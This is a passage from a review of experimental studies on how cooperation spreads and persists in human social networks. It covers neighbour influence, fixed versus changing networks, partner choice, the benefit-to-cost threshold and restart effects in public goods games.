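*Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) uses responses measured in an earlier experiment to estimate how neighbours affect overall cooperation. Without influence from neighbours, the model gives a cooperation rate of 28.4%. If people respond to the share of their neighbours who cooperate, the rate is 35.3% on any network. If they respond to the number who cooperate, the rate rises with the number of neighbours, to about 33% with four and 35% with eight. These estimates are approximate and work best when influence is weak, but they suggest that neighbours raise cooperation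 only slightly.

### Does cooperation spread three steps?

A year before Suri and Watts published their results, Fowler and Christakis claimed in *Cooperative behavior cascades in human social networks* (2010) that cooperation spreads much further. They reanalysed a laboratory experiment in which 240 people played six rounds in groups of four. Each person had 20 money units per round, and each unit contributed returned 0.4 to everyone in the group. People changed groups after every round and never met the same person twice.

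For each extra unit that one group member contributed, the others each contributed an estimated 0.19 units more in the next round, when they were grouped with different people. Those people then contributed 0.07 units more in the following round for each extra unit from the original person. In a version of the game where players could pay to punish group members, Fowler and Christakis also found an effect of 0.06 units at the third step.

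They concluded that each extra unit contributed in the first round led others to contribute about three more over the course of the game. This total combines 1.8 units from the three people who had been in the same group and 1.2 units from the nine people those three met next. It is probably too high, because they counted only statistically significant effects and used a method that estimates what people would have contributed if the game had not limited them to between 0 and 20 units.

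If influence passes from person to person, the effect at each step should be about 0.19 times the previous one. The effect at the second step should therefore be about 0.04, which is within the margin of error of the 0.07 that Fowler and Christakis found. In the game with punishment, the effect at the third step should be about 0.006, a tenth of the 0.06 they reported and well below the lower end of their margin of error, 0.02. Something else must have contributed to the third step; for example, people in the same session may have influenced one another by routes that the analysis missed.

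Suri and Watts pointed out that distance also meant something different in this analysis than it does on a fixed network. A person who contributes more for several rounds after meeting a generous group affects several later groups, so part of what looks like spread between people is one person's behaviour persisting over time. On a fixed network, a seed can influence someone two steps away only through a person who stays between them.

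A change in behaviour can nevertheless carry over to new people. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 people play ten rounds of a two-player prisoner's dilemma with a computer-run partner, then ten rounds with a new human partner. In the first of their two experiments, people whose first partner had always cooperated were more likely to cooperate with the second than people whose first partner had chosen at random. The effect was larger when the first partner had played tit for tat, copying the other player's last move.

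Fowler and Christakis's chain requires this carry-over at its first link. The carry-over also matters for the panel of 152, because someone who had met a generous seed in one game may have started the next expecting more cooperation.

Punishment may affect how far influence spreads. Fowler and Christakis found little difference between their two versions of the game. In *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks*, Bond (2019) compared several forms of punishment and found that cooperation spread from person to person under all of them. It spread further and lasted longer when punishment cost the punisher little and the punished player a lot.

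### Telling players about computer-run neighbours

Suri and Watts did not tell people that some of their neighbours might be run by a computer. Experimental economists generally object to such deception, while psychologists accept it if the benefit outweighs the harm. Suri and Watts thought a general notice about automated players would not have changed the results, but they did not test this.

Later experiments suggest that the effect of telling participants about bots depends on how specific the notice is. Half of Harrell and Traeger's participants learned that their first partner was a bot. Their odds of cooperating were about 65% lower than those of participants who thought they were playing with a person, and they also cooperated less with the human partner who followed.

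The label seems to matter less in larger groups. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025), 1,997 people played against 20 bots in a game where the less popular choice paid more. Knowing that the others were bots changed people's choices by only about 1%. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a public goods game between three people and one computer-run player labelled as either a human or an AI. The group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but the label did not.

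Players in that last experiment saw only anonymous totals, but Suri and Watts's players saw each neighbour's contribution. Telling players which neighbours were automated would probably have weakened the effect of the seeds. Telling them only that some players were automated might have made little difference.

### Fixed and changing networks

In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013), Jordan, Rand and colleagues looked for the spread of cooperation in data from Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), an experiment with no planted players. Groups of about 20 people, recruited on Mechanical Turk, played a donation game in which a cooperator gave up 50 points per neighbour and each neighbour received 100. In one condition the network was fixed. In the others, 10% or 30% of all pairs of players were selected after each round, and one member of each selected pair could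 make or cut the link between them.

Jordan and colleagues analysed when people switched between cooperating and defecting, and found that both behaviours spread on the fixed network. A defector's odds of switching to cooperation were about 2.2 times as high when all their neighbours had cooperated as when all had defected. A cooperator's odds of switching to defection were about a tenth as high when all their neighbours had cooperated as when all had defected. As in moody conditional cooperation, people responded to their neighbours much more strongly after cooperating, but here they also responded after defecting.

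That second response was absent from earlier experiments on fixed networks. Jordan and colleagues suggest that their players were more willing to follow cooperative neighbours because they could not see that defectors earned more. The payoffs may also explain it, since Horita and colleagues found the same response in another donation game. Nobody has yet tested these explanations by varying the payoffs and the information about earnings separately.

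When players could often change their links, defection still spread from the start, but cooperation spread only from about the fifth round. Before then, defectors often switched to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. Jordan and colleagues think these players wanted to attract new cooperative neighbours. In support, they found that people who had just gained more new neighbours responded less to what their neighbours had done. By the fifth round, players were forming few new links, and the network had become more like a fixed one.

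### Past actions and planted neighbours

Jordan and colleagues compared people by what their neighbours had done in the last round, which can make neighbours seem to influence a player when they don't. For example, one player might cooperate in 80% of rounds whatever the neighbours do, and the neighbours might respond by cooperating too. After a round in which this player defects, most of the neighbours will have cooperated, and the player has an 80% chance of switching back. Another player might cooperate in only 20% of rounds, again whatever the neighbours do, so the neighbours mostly defect. After defecting, this player has only a 20% chance of switching to cooperation.

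Comparing the two would show that defectors with cooperative neighbours switch to cooperation more often, even though all the influence ran from the players to their neighbours. Jordan and colleagues controlled for the round and the number of neighbours, but neither control would remove this problem.

Letting players choose their partners makes it worse. Ando, Nishi and Handcock (2025), in *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games*, analysed 20 games of six people each, recruited worldwide through the website Prolific in November 2024. The payoffs were the same as in the experiment that Jordan and colleagues analysed. After each of the seven rounds, some pairs of players could form or cut a link. Forming one needed both players' consent, but either could cut one alone.

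Ando and colleagues modelled the formation and survival of links separately. The odds of a link forming were about 2.9 times higher between two cooperators than between a cooperator and a defector, and the odds of an existing link surviving were about 5.3 times higher. People were also more likely to link to others of similar wealth and less likely to form links that would connect two of their own neighbours. Cooperators in these games therefore had cooperative neighbours partly because they chose them. A researcher who looked only at neighbours' actions could mistake this choice for influence.

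Fowler and Christakis's data avoid part of the problem because the organisers decided who met whom and nobody met twice. Seeds avoid more of it because the researchers also control the neighbour's action. Verginer and colleagues therefore used scripted players to study how a group affects a person without the person affecting the group.

The drawback of seeds is that they don't respond to participants as real neighbours do. A real neighbour who has contributed 10 points may stop if others contribute nothing, which gives participants a reason to contribute. A seed never stops, so a participant who notices this can take advantage of it without losing anything. Harrell and Traeger's participants kept cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, who did respond to them. Planting seeds that play tit for tat on a network would show how much people's behaviour towards neighbours depends on whether those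 neighbours can respond, though a seed with several neighbours would need a rule for combining their actions.

### Neighbours with different personalities

Researchers can also change a neighbourhood by choosing its members. Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019), in *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, used a 40-item questionnaire to measure psychopathic traits, such as low empathy and a lack of guilt, in students at the University of Southampton. They placed 190 of the students on rings of 5 to 11 people, where each person had two neighbours, and had them play a donation game for 50 rounds. A cooperator gave up 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 60.

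Testori and colleagues classed the quarter of students with the highest scores as "high" in psychopathic traits. They formed nine groups with no such students, six with about 20% and eight with about half, and spaced these students evenly around each ring. Under their statistical model, a typical player cooperates about 70% of the time in the groups with none, 62% in the groups with a fifth and 49% in the groups with half. Only the groups with half differed significantly from those with none.

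The difference remained when Testori and colleagues took each player's own scores into account. They concluded that belonging to a mixed group made people cooperate less, whatever their own personality. This would fit conditional cooperation, since a few people who defect more often could lead their neighbours to defect too.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The model allows for each player making 50 choices, but not for players in the same ring influencing one another. There were only 23 rings, so the true uncertainty is larger. Students also counted as "high" only relative to the rest of the sample, and the whole sample scored far below the general population. Scores ranged from 85 to 111 with an average of 98, and any score above 101 counted as high. Such a small difference in personality seems unlikely to lower cooperation by 20 percentage points on its own.

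Testori and colleagues could have tested the influence of neighbours more directly by comparing only the low-scoring students across the three kinds of group. If these students cooperated less when they had high-scoring neighbours, the neighbours would be the most likely reason. Assigning low-scoring students to the groups at random would make the test even more convincing.

### Varying many features at once

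Most of these experiments varied only one or two features, so researchers cannot easily tell why their results differ. Suri and Watts's game differed from the one in Madrid in its payoffs, its number of rounds, how many neighbours people had and whether they saw their neighbours' earnings. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) instead varied 14 features of a public goods game at once, including group size (2 to 20 people), the number of rounds (1 to 30), the return on contributions, whether players could chat and whether they saw one another's earnings.

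They recruited 7,100 people, mostly through Prolific and some through Mechanical Turk, and tested 360 combinations of features. Each combination with punishment had an otherwise identical counterpart without it. They ran the first 320 once each, to cover as many combinations as possible, and ran the other 40 for 8 to 12 games each, to check their predictions.

Punishment raised the average contribution from 73% to 80% of what people could give. Its effect on group earnings ranged from a 43% gain to a 44% loss, depending on the other features. Whether players could chat mattered most for predicting this effect. Some features mattered only in combination. For example, longer games made punishment more useful only when players could chat. A statistical model fitted to the first 320 combinations explained about half of the variation in the new ones. None of the 53 academics and 500 members of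 the public who made predictions did better than the model.

These groups had no network, so the results don't show how much a network's shape or a person's neighbours matter. But the same method could be used to test this. Researchers could vary the benefit and cost of cooperating, the number of neighbours, the links between them, the number of rounds and whether players keep their neighbours, and see which combinations sustain cooperation. Such a study would need many people, because each network provides only one independent result. With 24 players per network, 7,100 people would fill about 295 games, four times as many as Suri and Watts ran on networks.

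## When a fixed network holds cooperation up

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived a rule that cooperation can spread on a network when the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is greater than the number of neighbours, k. In 2014 Rand and colleagues ran experiments in which they set both quantities and compared fixed networks with networks reshuffled every round. When b/c exceeded k, the share of players cooperating on fixed networks settled above half. When b/c was lower, or when players changed neighbours every round, cooperation kept falling. These experiments are the main evidence that a fixed network can sustain cooperation.

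### Rings with two, four and six neighbours

Rand and colleagues began with 109 students at Yale, in 13 laboratory sessions of about eight people. Each student had two neighbours on a ring (k = 2) and played 50 rounds of a donation game with b = 60 and c = 10 (b/c = 6). In seven sessions everyone kept the same place. In the other six, everyone moved to a random place after each round, and the students knew this. After each round they saw what their neighbours had chosen and earned.

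Cooperation did not differ significantly between the two conditions in the first round. In the last 25 rounds, about 76% of choices were cooperative with fixed neighbours and 58% with reshuffled ones. Rand and colleagues show the rates only in graphs, so these figures are estimates from their regressions for a session of average size. When they counted each session only once, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Even the reshuffled students cooperated almost twice as often as the reshuffled pupils in Aragon. The large benefit probably explains part of this difference, and the small sessions, in which players soon met the same people again, may also have contributed.

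For the second experiment, Rand and colleagues recruited 1,163 people on Mechanical Turk and ran 48 sessions of about 24 people and 15 rounds each. They kept the cost at 10 points per neighbour and tested every combination of three benefits (20, 40 and 60 points) and three numbers of neighbours (two, four and six). Only three of the nine combinations have b/c above k: a ratio of 4 or 6 with two neighbours, and a ratio of 6 with four. They also ran these three with reshuffled players. The table gives cooperation rates, estimated in the same way as for the laboratory experiment.

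| Condition | Sessions | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, b/c above k | 12 | 65% | 53% |
| Fixed, b/c equal to k or below it | 24 | 61% | 36% |
| Reshuffled every round, b/c above k | 12 | 61% | 42% |

On the fixed rings with b/c above k, cooperation dropped early and showed no further trend after round 8. In the other two conditions it continued to fall after that round. "Stable" cooperation therefore means a little over half the players cooperating for 15 rounds online, and about three-quarters for 50 rounds in the laboratory. Rand and colleagues tested only the most favourable combination in the laboratory.

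It is less certain that the dividing line lies exactly at b/c = k. The combinations above the line have larger benefits and fewer neighbours than those below it, and either difference could raise cooperation gradually rather than at a threshold. When Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c, the effect of being above the line on last-round cooperation shrank by about a third and was only just significant. They did not also control for k, even though the combinations above the line at any given b/c are those with the fewest neighbours.

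The three combinations where b/c equals k give better evidence for a threshold. They ended with significantly less cooperation than the combinations where b/c is greater than k, but not significantly more than those where b/c is less than k. A gradual effect should have produced two similar differences, because average b/c rises by 1.33 and the average number of neighbours falls by 1.33 from each group to the next. But each group had only 12 sessions, and the fact that only one difference was significant does not prove that the two differ in size.

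### What clusters were worth to cooperators

Rand and colleagues measured clustering by comparing what share of cooperators' neighbours cooperated with the same share for defectors. On the fixed rings with b/c above k, the share was 14 percentage points higher for cooperators. On the other fixed rings, and with reshuffling, the difference was close to zero.

On a ring where each player has two neighbours and the benefit is 60 points, a cooperator whose share of cooperating neighbours is 14 percentage points higher than a defector's receives 0.14 × 2 × 60, or about 17 points, more per round. Cooperating costs 20 points, so clustering offsets most of the cost. With any number of neighbours, it offsets the full cost when the difference in shares is greater than c/b, the cost per neighbour divided by the benefit, which is 1/6 here and 1/4 at a benefit of 40.

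Their earnings are consistent with this calculation. When b/c was above k, cooperators earned about 7 points a round less than defectors in the same session, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When b/c was at or below k, they earned about 43 points less. The clusters removed most of the disadvantage of cooperating, but cooperators still did not earn more than defectors.

Clusters of cooperators lasted because their members seldom switched to defection. A cooperator whose neighbours had all cooperated switched 5.1% of the time when b/c was above k, 14.1% of the time on the other fixed rings, and 28% of the time in the Plön experiment. At these rates, a player surrounded by cooperators would keep cooperating for about 20, 7 and 4 rounds on average. Players surrounded by defectors tried cooperating about equally often whatever the payoffs, in 17.4% of cases when b/c was above k and 15.7%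 elsewhere.

Such lapses raise the ratio that the theory requires. With a lapse rate of 5.1%, Rand and colleagues calculate that b/c must exceed 3.35 for two neighbours and 4.99 for four, and all three of their combinations still meet the requirement. The low lapse rate also needs explaining. They suggest that the students in Plön lapsed so often because they correctly judged that their game was poorly suited to cooperation. If so, people were responding to the payoffs before any cluster could form.

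Reshuffling soon separated neighbouring cooperators who had done well together, so no cluster could last. Defectors kept the full advantage of not contributing, which was 20 points a round with two neighbours and 40 with four.

### Why the earlier networks failed

Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments found no benefit from a fixed network because the payoffs were too low for the number of neighbours. The table lists the ratios they give.

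| Experiment | b/c or its equivalent | Neighbours | Above k? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 3 | 4 | No |
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | No, equal |
| Suri and Watts | 2.7 (3.3 by the calculation given earlier) | 5 | No |
| Rand and colleagues, 2011, fixed network | 2 | 3.3 on average | No |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 5.7 | 8 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, Aragon | 5.7 | 4, or 3.1 on average | Yes |
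| Kirchkamp and Nagel | 5 | 4 | Yes |

The payoffs of 7 and 10 in Madrid and Aragon do not make a donation game. The donation game that looks most similar has b = 10 and c = 3, which pays 7 for mutual cooperation and 10 for defecting on a cooperator. Its b/c ratio of 3.3 is lower than the number of neighbours on either lattice, so the rule would account for both failures. But a cooperator in that game also loses 3 for every defecting neighbour, while the players in Spain lost nothing, so the ratio does not describe the game they played.

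The figure of 5.7 comes from the general formula given earlier, which amounts to dividing the average benefit of a neighbour's cooperation by the average cost of cooperating. The benefit is 10 to a defector and 7 to a cooperator, or 8.5 on average. The cost is 3 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, or 1.5 on average. The formula is correct for the theory's simulated players, whose choices depend only weakly on payoffs, so that both actions are about equally common. It is a poorer guide to how tempting defection is inside a cluster, where cooperation has to hold. There, each link costs a cooperator 3 and brings in 7, a ratio of only 2.3. In a donation game, the ratio is the same inside a cluster as outside it.

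The rule does not explain the result in Aragon, where it predicted cooperation. Rand and colleagues point out that the organisers there ran each network only once and that school pupils may have experimented more than adults. The first point is not very persuasive, because distant parts of the lattice were like separate groups at first, and cooperation fell quickly throughout. The second is plausible, since frequent lapses break up clusters of cooperators, but nobody has compared pupils with adults in the same game.

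Kirchkamp and Nagel's experiment is easier to discount. Their players were not told the payoffs and had to infer them from what they and their neighbours earned, so they had good reason to try both actions. In several of the other experiments, players could not see their neighbours' earnings, so they could not have copied successful neighbours.

The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* lists a low benefit-to-cost ratio as one possible reason for the failures, along with the number and position of the first cooperators and people's habit of matching the cooperation around them regardless of payoff. On a ring of 24 people, a few cooperators who happen to start side by side can make a visible difference, which is one reason to run more than four sessions per combination.

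### Clusters or reciprocity

The rule assumes that players copy successful neighbours, but in most experiments people hardly did so. Rand and colleagues suggest that the same condition may hold for other kinds of players, such as those who cooperate as long as this does not leave them worse off than if everyone had defected. When b/c is above k, one cooperating neighbour is enough for such a player to cooperate. With two neighbours and a benefit of 60, a cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 60 − 20 = 40 points. With six neighbours and a benefit of 40, that cooperator would earn 40 − 60 = −20.

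Reciprocity also leads to the condition b/c > k. Suppose that each neighbour cooperates with a probability equal to the share of their own neighbours who cooperated in the last round. A player who cooperates instead of defecting raises that share by 1/k for each of k neighbours, so on average one more neighbour cooperates in the next round, whatever the value of k. This is worth b to the player, which exceeds the cost of cooperating, ck, if b/c > k.

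Real responses are weaker than this, which raises the threshold, but neighbours who cooperate more also influence later rounds, which lowers it. The calculation may still explain the failure in Aragon. On the lattice there, cooperating when two of four neighbours cooperated cost a player 6 units. If neighbours responded with a slope of 0.62, as fitted in Madrid for players who had just cooperated, the player would get back 0.62 × 7, or about 4 units, in the next round. On Rand and colleagues' ring, with two neighbours and a benefit of 60, the same response would return 37 points for a cost of 20.

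Reshuffling removes both reciprocity and clusters, so comparing fixed and reshuffled rings does not show whether reciprocity or clusters mattered. The effect of the number of neighbours does not show this either, because Martínez-Martínez and Normann found less cooperation in larger groups even where no clusters could form. The risk of trusting more partners at once may also explain why rings with two neighbours did better than rings with six.

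A ring and a set of separate groups can give people the same number of neighbours and the same payoffs, but a cluster can spread only on the ring. Comparing them would therefore separate the two explanations. Kirchkamp and Nagel made this comparison with four neighbours and found more cooperation in the separate groups, but their players did not know the payoffs. A better test would use two neighbours and a b/c of 6, where the fixed ring is known to sustain cooperation.

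If people foresaw that lasting neighbours could reward them, they should have cooperated more in the first round on fixed rings than when their neighbours were reshuffled. In both of Rand and colleagues' experiments, first-round cooperation was not significantly higher on the fixed rings, and the difference developed during play. This was so even though the reshuffled players in the laboratory knew from the instructions that their neighbours would change.

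### Players who learn only from their own earnings

This gradual divergence is expected if players simply learn from experience. Ezaki and Masuda simulated such players on the same kind of ring. Each player's intended chance of cooperating started at 80% and then rose or fell with their own earnings, as in the 2016 model of Ezaki and colleagues.

They set the target (the amount players hope to earn) at 1 per neighbour, the cost at 1, and the benefit at 2 or 6. The table applies their formula to a player with two neighbours after the first round.

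| First round | b/c = 6: earnings per neighbour | New intended chance | b/c = 2: earnings per neighbour | New intended chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, no neighbour did | −1 | 50% | −1 | 50% |
| Cooperated, one neighbour did | 2 | 84% | 0 | 64% |
| Cooperated, both neighbours did | 5 | 93% | 1 | 80% |
| Defected, no neighbour cooperated | 0 | 84% | 0 | 84% |
| Defected, one neighbour cooperated | 3 | 50% | 1 | 80% |
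| Defected, both neighbours cooperated | 6 | 19% | 2 | 64% |

With a b/c of 6, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to become more cooperative, so two adjacent cooperators reinforce each other whatever their other neighbours do. Under reshuffling they would soon separate, and one of them might land between two defectors. With a b/c of 2, even a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours only just reaches the target. No outcome makes a cooperator more cooperative, so a fixed ring has no mutually reinforcing pairs to preserve.

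Ezaki and Masuda averaged 1,000 simulations of 100 players over 50 rounds. With two neighbours and a b/c of 6, cooperation was higher on the fixed ring than on the reshuffled one, and cooperators had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did. With a b/c of 2, the two rings hardly differed. At a b/c of 6, cooperation was also higher on the fixed ring for many other targets and rates of accidental choices, but the difference shrank as the number of neighbours grew.

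The simulations therefore reproduce the main pattern in Rand and colleagues' results without any copying or foresight. Ezaki and Masuda did not fit the simulations to people's choices. They also tried only two values of b/c, so they did not test whether the advantage begins where b/c exceeds k. In the model, the advantage shrinks gradually as the number of neighbours grows, which would also be compatible with the human data.

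### Letting players choose their partners

Cooperation has held up on fixed networks only when the benefit was large and players had few neighbours. Partner choice sustains cooperation under much worse conditions. In the 2011 experiment by Rand and colleagues, the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was only 2, yet cooperation stayed high when players could reconsider 30% of all pairs per round. Cooperation declined when they could reconsider only 10%, when the network was fixed, and when it was reshuffled.

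In *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013) used the same payoffs and varied the share of pairs that players could reconsider each round from 0% to 100% in nine steps. They recruited 1,529 people for 90 games of 15 rounds, with about 17 people per game. Cooperation began at 65% on average and declined under most of these rates. It held up best when players could reconsider 70% of the pairs.

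At low rates, players could make only a few links, so they accepted almost any partner, including defectors. At 100%, defectors linked to cooperators faster than cooperators could cut them off, because in this design nobody could refuse a new link. Cooperators who could not escape defectors started defecting. Shirado and colleagues estimated that a cooperator became more likely than not to switch once fewer than 42% of their neighbours cooperated. They estimated that a defector became more likely than not to switch back only when more than 86% did, so cooperation is hard to restore once a group loses it.

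Cooperation visibly declined in their games at 30%, the rate at which it had held up in 2011. The length of the games may explain the difference. According to Jordan and colleagues, each round in the 2011 design had an 80% chance of leading to another. Those games should have lasted five rounds on average, so a slow decline would have been harder to see. With only ten games at each rate, the exact best rate is also uncertain.

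Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, let people in groups of 24 see everyone's recent choices, propose links to anyone and refuse any proposal. Over 12 rounds, cooperation declined steadily on fixed networks, but when players could change partners often, it stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end. One change of partner every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly, and more frequent changes raised it further, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

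Players in these games rarely cut links with defectors, and cutting made up only 10% of the changes. They had good reason. A cooperator lost 1 point from a link to a defector but earned 4 from a new link to another cooperator, so adding a link was worth more than cutting one. Wang and colleagues then raised the loss from cooperating with a defector to 5 points and changed the payoff for mutual defection from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 1. Cutting rose to 22% of the changes, and in seven of nine games cooperation was above 90% in at least nine of the 12 rounds.

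The players had a lot of practice, as 108 people filled the 2,256 places in 94 games, about 21 games each. They played on both fixed and changing networks, in random order, so practice does not explain the difference between these conditions. But newcomers might not cooperate as much.

The rule for fixed networks cannot explain how partner choice supports cooperation. In Shirado and colleagues' games, players formed links until about two-thirds of all possible links existed, which gave each person about ten neighbours at a b/c of 2. Cooperating benefited players in these games because it attracted and kept partners.

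### Moving away from defectors

People can also leave uncooperative neighbours by moving. Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015), in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, placed 80 people in groups of 20, each on an 8-by-8 grid with opposite edges joined, leaving 44 squares empty. In every round, each player chose one action for all neighbours on the eight surrounding squares and could then move to an adjacent empty square. Cooperation started near 40% and settled near 20%, as on many fixed networks.

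Their payoffs (6 for mutual cooperation, 8 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector) resemble a donation game with a b/c of 3. Players began with an average of 2.4 neighbours and moved closer together until they had about four. The rule would have favoured cooperation at first but not later, although it does not strictly apply to players who move.

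Clusters of cooperators formed in most sessions and broke up within a few rounds. When a cooperator at the edge of a cluster moved away from a defector, they also left the other cooperators. Those who stayed were exploited until they defected too. Defectors moved towards cooperators. Antonioni and colleagues conclude that players need to be able to cut links one at a time. All the sessions allowed movement, so the comparison with a fixed grid relies on other experiments with different payoffs and densities. A cooperator earned nothing from a defecting neighbour or an empty square, so moving away from a defector raised their earnings only if it gave them more cooperating neighbours.

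### Answering each neighbour separately

The simplest way to let players respond to a single defector is to let them choose a separate action for each neighbour. In *The Concomitance of Prosociality and Social Networking Agency*, Jia, Romić and colleagues (2023) had 735 people play a donation game on a lattice, with a benefit of 6 and a cost of 2. Some players had to choose one action for all their neighbours, while "free" players could cooperate with one neighbour and defect on another. Cooperation rose steadily as the share of free players increased from 0% to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

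When no players could choose a separate action for each neighbour, most defected most of the time. When everyone could, most players answered each neighbour in kind, and the next largest group mostly cooperated. Jia and colleagues conclude that many apparent defectors would behave differently if they could respond to each neighbour separately. Cooperation was already considerably higher in the first round when everyone had this freedom, so the prospect of answering neighbours separately changed how people opened the game. In Rand and colleagues' experiments, the prospect of keeping the same neighbours did not have this effect.

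Responding separately to each of a few neighbours can even support cooperation in a much larger group. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues had 646 people play 20 rounds in groups of 39 on average. Each round, players first chose how much of 20 units to put into a common pool, which the organisers doubled and divided equally. In a group of 39, a contributor got back only about 0.05 units for each unit given. Each player then played a separate prisoner's dilemma with each of two fixed neighbours on a ring, in which they could pay 6 units to give that neighbour 18.

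Contributions fell by about 0.35 units per round when people could not see what their two neighbours had contributed to the pool before choosing how to treat them. When they could, contributions fell by only 0.05 units per round and averaged 5.7 units more. People withheld cooperation from neighbours who had given less than they had. A low contributor did not respond if only one neighbour did this, but gave about 2 units more in the next round if both did.

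Hauser and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 people, each with only one neighbour, and let the control group see the contribution of a randomly chosen person. Contributions again held steady when people could respond to a neighbour's contribution and fell when they could not. The average difference was 1.5 units, about a quarter of the difference in the smaller groups, where each person had two neighbours and the control group saw nobody's contributions.

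## Reshuffling between games: restarts and the long run

Letting players cut links or answer each neighbour separately changes the rules of the game. A smaller change is to keep the single action and the fixed network but give players new neighbours after each multi-round game. This may help because of the restart effect, which economists discovered in public goods games: cooperation jumps when a new game begins, then declines again. In the longest experiment with repeated restarts, people played up to 400 games each, in pairs.

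### A surprise second game

In *Why Free Ride*, Andreoni (1988) had students play a public goods game in groups of five for ten rounds. Each student received 50 tokens per round. A token paid 1 cent to a student who kept it. A contributed token paid half a cent to every member of the group, including the contributor. Students saw only their group's total contribution. Some stayed in the same group throughout, and others moved to a random new group after every round.

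Contributions began near 25 tokens in both conditions and fell to about 6 in the fixed groups and 12 in the reshuffled ones. A common explanation for the decline was that players learn that keeping their tokens pays more. To test this, Andreoni told 35 of the 70 students after the tenth round that there was time for ten more. If students had learned not to contribute, they should have kept contributing little. Instead, average contributions in the fixed groups returned to within 0.2 tokens of their first-round level, although neither the rules nor the group members had changed. In the reshuffled groups they rose only from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens and fell to 5.3 two rounds later.

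Andreoni restarted only three fixed groups and one pool of 20 reshuffled students, and stopped after three more rounds because the money ran out. Croson's replication, *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996), ran all ten extra rounds with groups of four, and again the restart had a larger effect in fixed groups. But in the first ten rounds, Andreoni's reshuffled students contributed more than those in fixed groups, while Croson's contributed less. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) lists 13 such comparisons. Fixed groups contributed more in five, reshuffled groups in four, and neither in the other four.

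In *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, Chaudhuri (2018) had 188 people play in groups of four and unexpectedly restarted the game before rounds 11 and 16. Some participants also had to predict what the others would contribute. The table gives average contributions out of 10 tokens.

| Condition | People | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 15 | Round 16 | Round 20 |
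|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 44 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Fixed groups, with predictions | 64 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Reshuffled every round | 36 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Reshuffled every round, with predictions | 44 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Both restarts raised contributions significantly in fixed groups, and neither did in reshuffled groups. Having to predict the others' contributions made the increase at the first restart in fixed groups much smaller, 1.3 tokens instead of 4.5. Predictions rose at the first restart from 3.4 to 4.3 tokens in fixed groups but hardly changed in reshuffled groups. People in fixed groups therefore expected larger contributions from the same three groupmates who had just let them down.

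### Why cooperation jumps

Restarts might revive cooperation simply because people enjoy a fresh start. Brandts, Rott and Solà (2015), in *Not just like starting over*, suggest that landmarks such as a new week or season can revive cooperation by creating a sense of a new beginning. If that were the whole explanation, reshuffled players should respond to a restart as strongly as players in fixed groups.

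Players may also contribute early in a game to encourage others to do the same. This makes sense only if the same people will be there in later rounds and enough rounds remain, so it is consistent with the difference between fixed and reshuffled groups. A third possibility is that players drop their grudges at a restart. Someone who stopped contributing in round 6 to punish a groupmate may be willing to try again when a new game begins. This also predicts a larger jump in fixed groups, where players had particular groupmates to resent. Andreoni combines these two ideas, suggesting that groups struggle to establish a norm and that a restart lets them try again at the highest level they had reached.

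Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, ran two tests that help to separate these causes. When players could not see each other's contributions, and so could not influence one another, the restart effect disappeared. The effect still occurred when players knew their groupmates were computers programmed to replicate human decisions. Burton-Chellew concludes that people contribute after a restart out of self-interest, to influence others, and that some are confused enough to try to influence computers.

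The first test counts against a pure fresh start, since players who could not see contributions also began a new game. But it does not separate influence from grudges, because players who never see contributions can neither influence each other through them nor resent them. The second test is harder to reconcile with grudges, since people would have to resent computers. It also fits with habit: people may start any new game in the way that usually works with others, without believing that it will work on a computer.

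Researchers disagree about how many players are confused. One team made people pass a quiz before playing and then classed only 2.5% to 4% of them as misunderstanding the game. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that, in one of that team's two experiments, 74% of players who had passed the quiz still got a different comprehension question wrong.

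The restart effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, usually of five people, repaid a joint loan in monthly instalments. Members could gain by leaving others to pay part of their share, but if the group failed to repay the full loan, every member lost access to future credit. Among groups that took another loan, the share of the instalment paid fell by an average of 0.6 percentage points per month and rose by 4.2 points when the new loan began, although the membership was mostly the same.

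In interviews, borrowers said members grew "tired of paying". Sabin and colleagues conclude that motivation wears off and a restart temporarily renews it. Learning does not explain the rebounds well, since borrowers who had been through several loans already knew the rules and each other. But each new loan also came with fresh cash and a reminder from staff about the group's responsibilities, and either could have raised repayments without changing how members felt.

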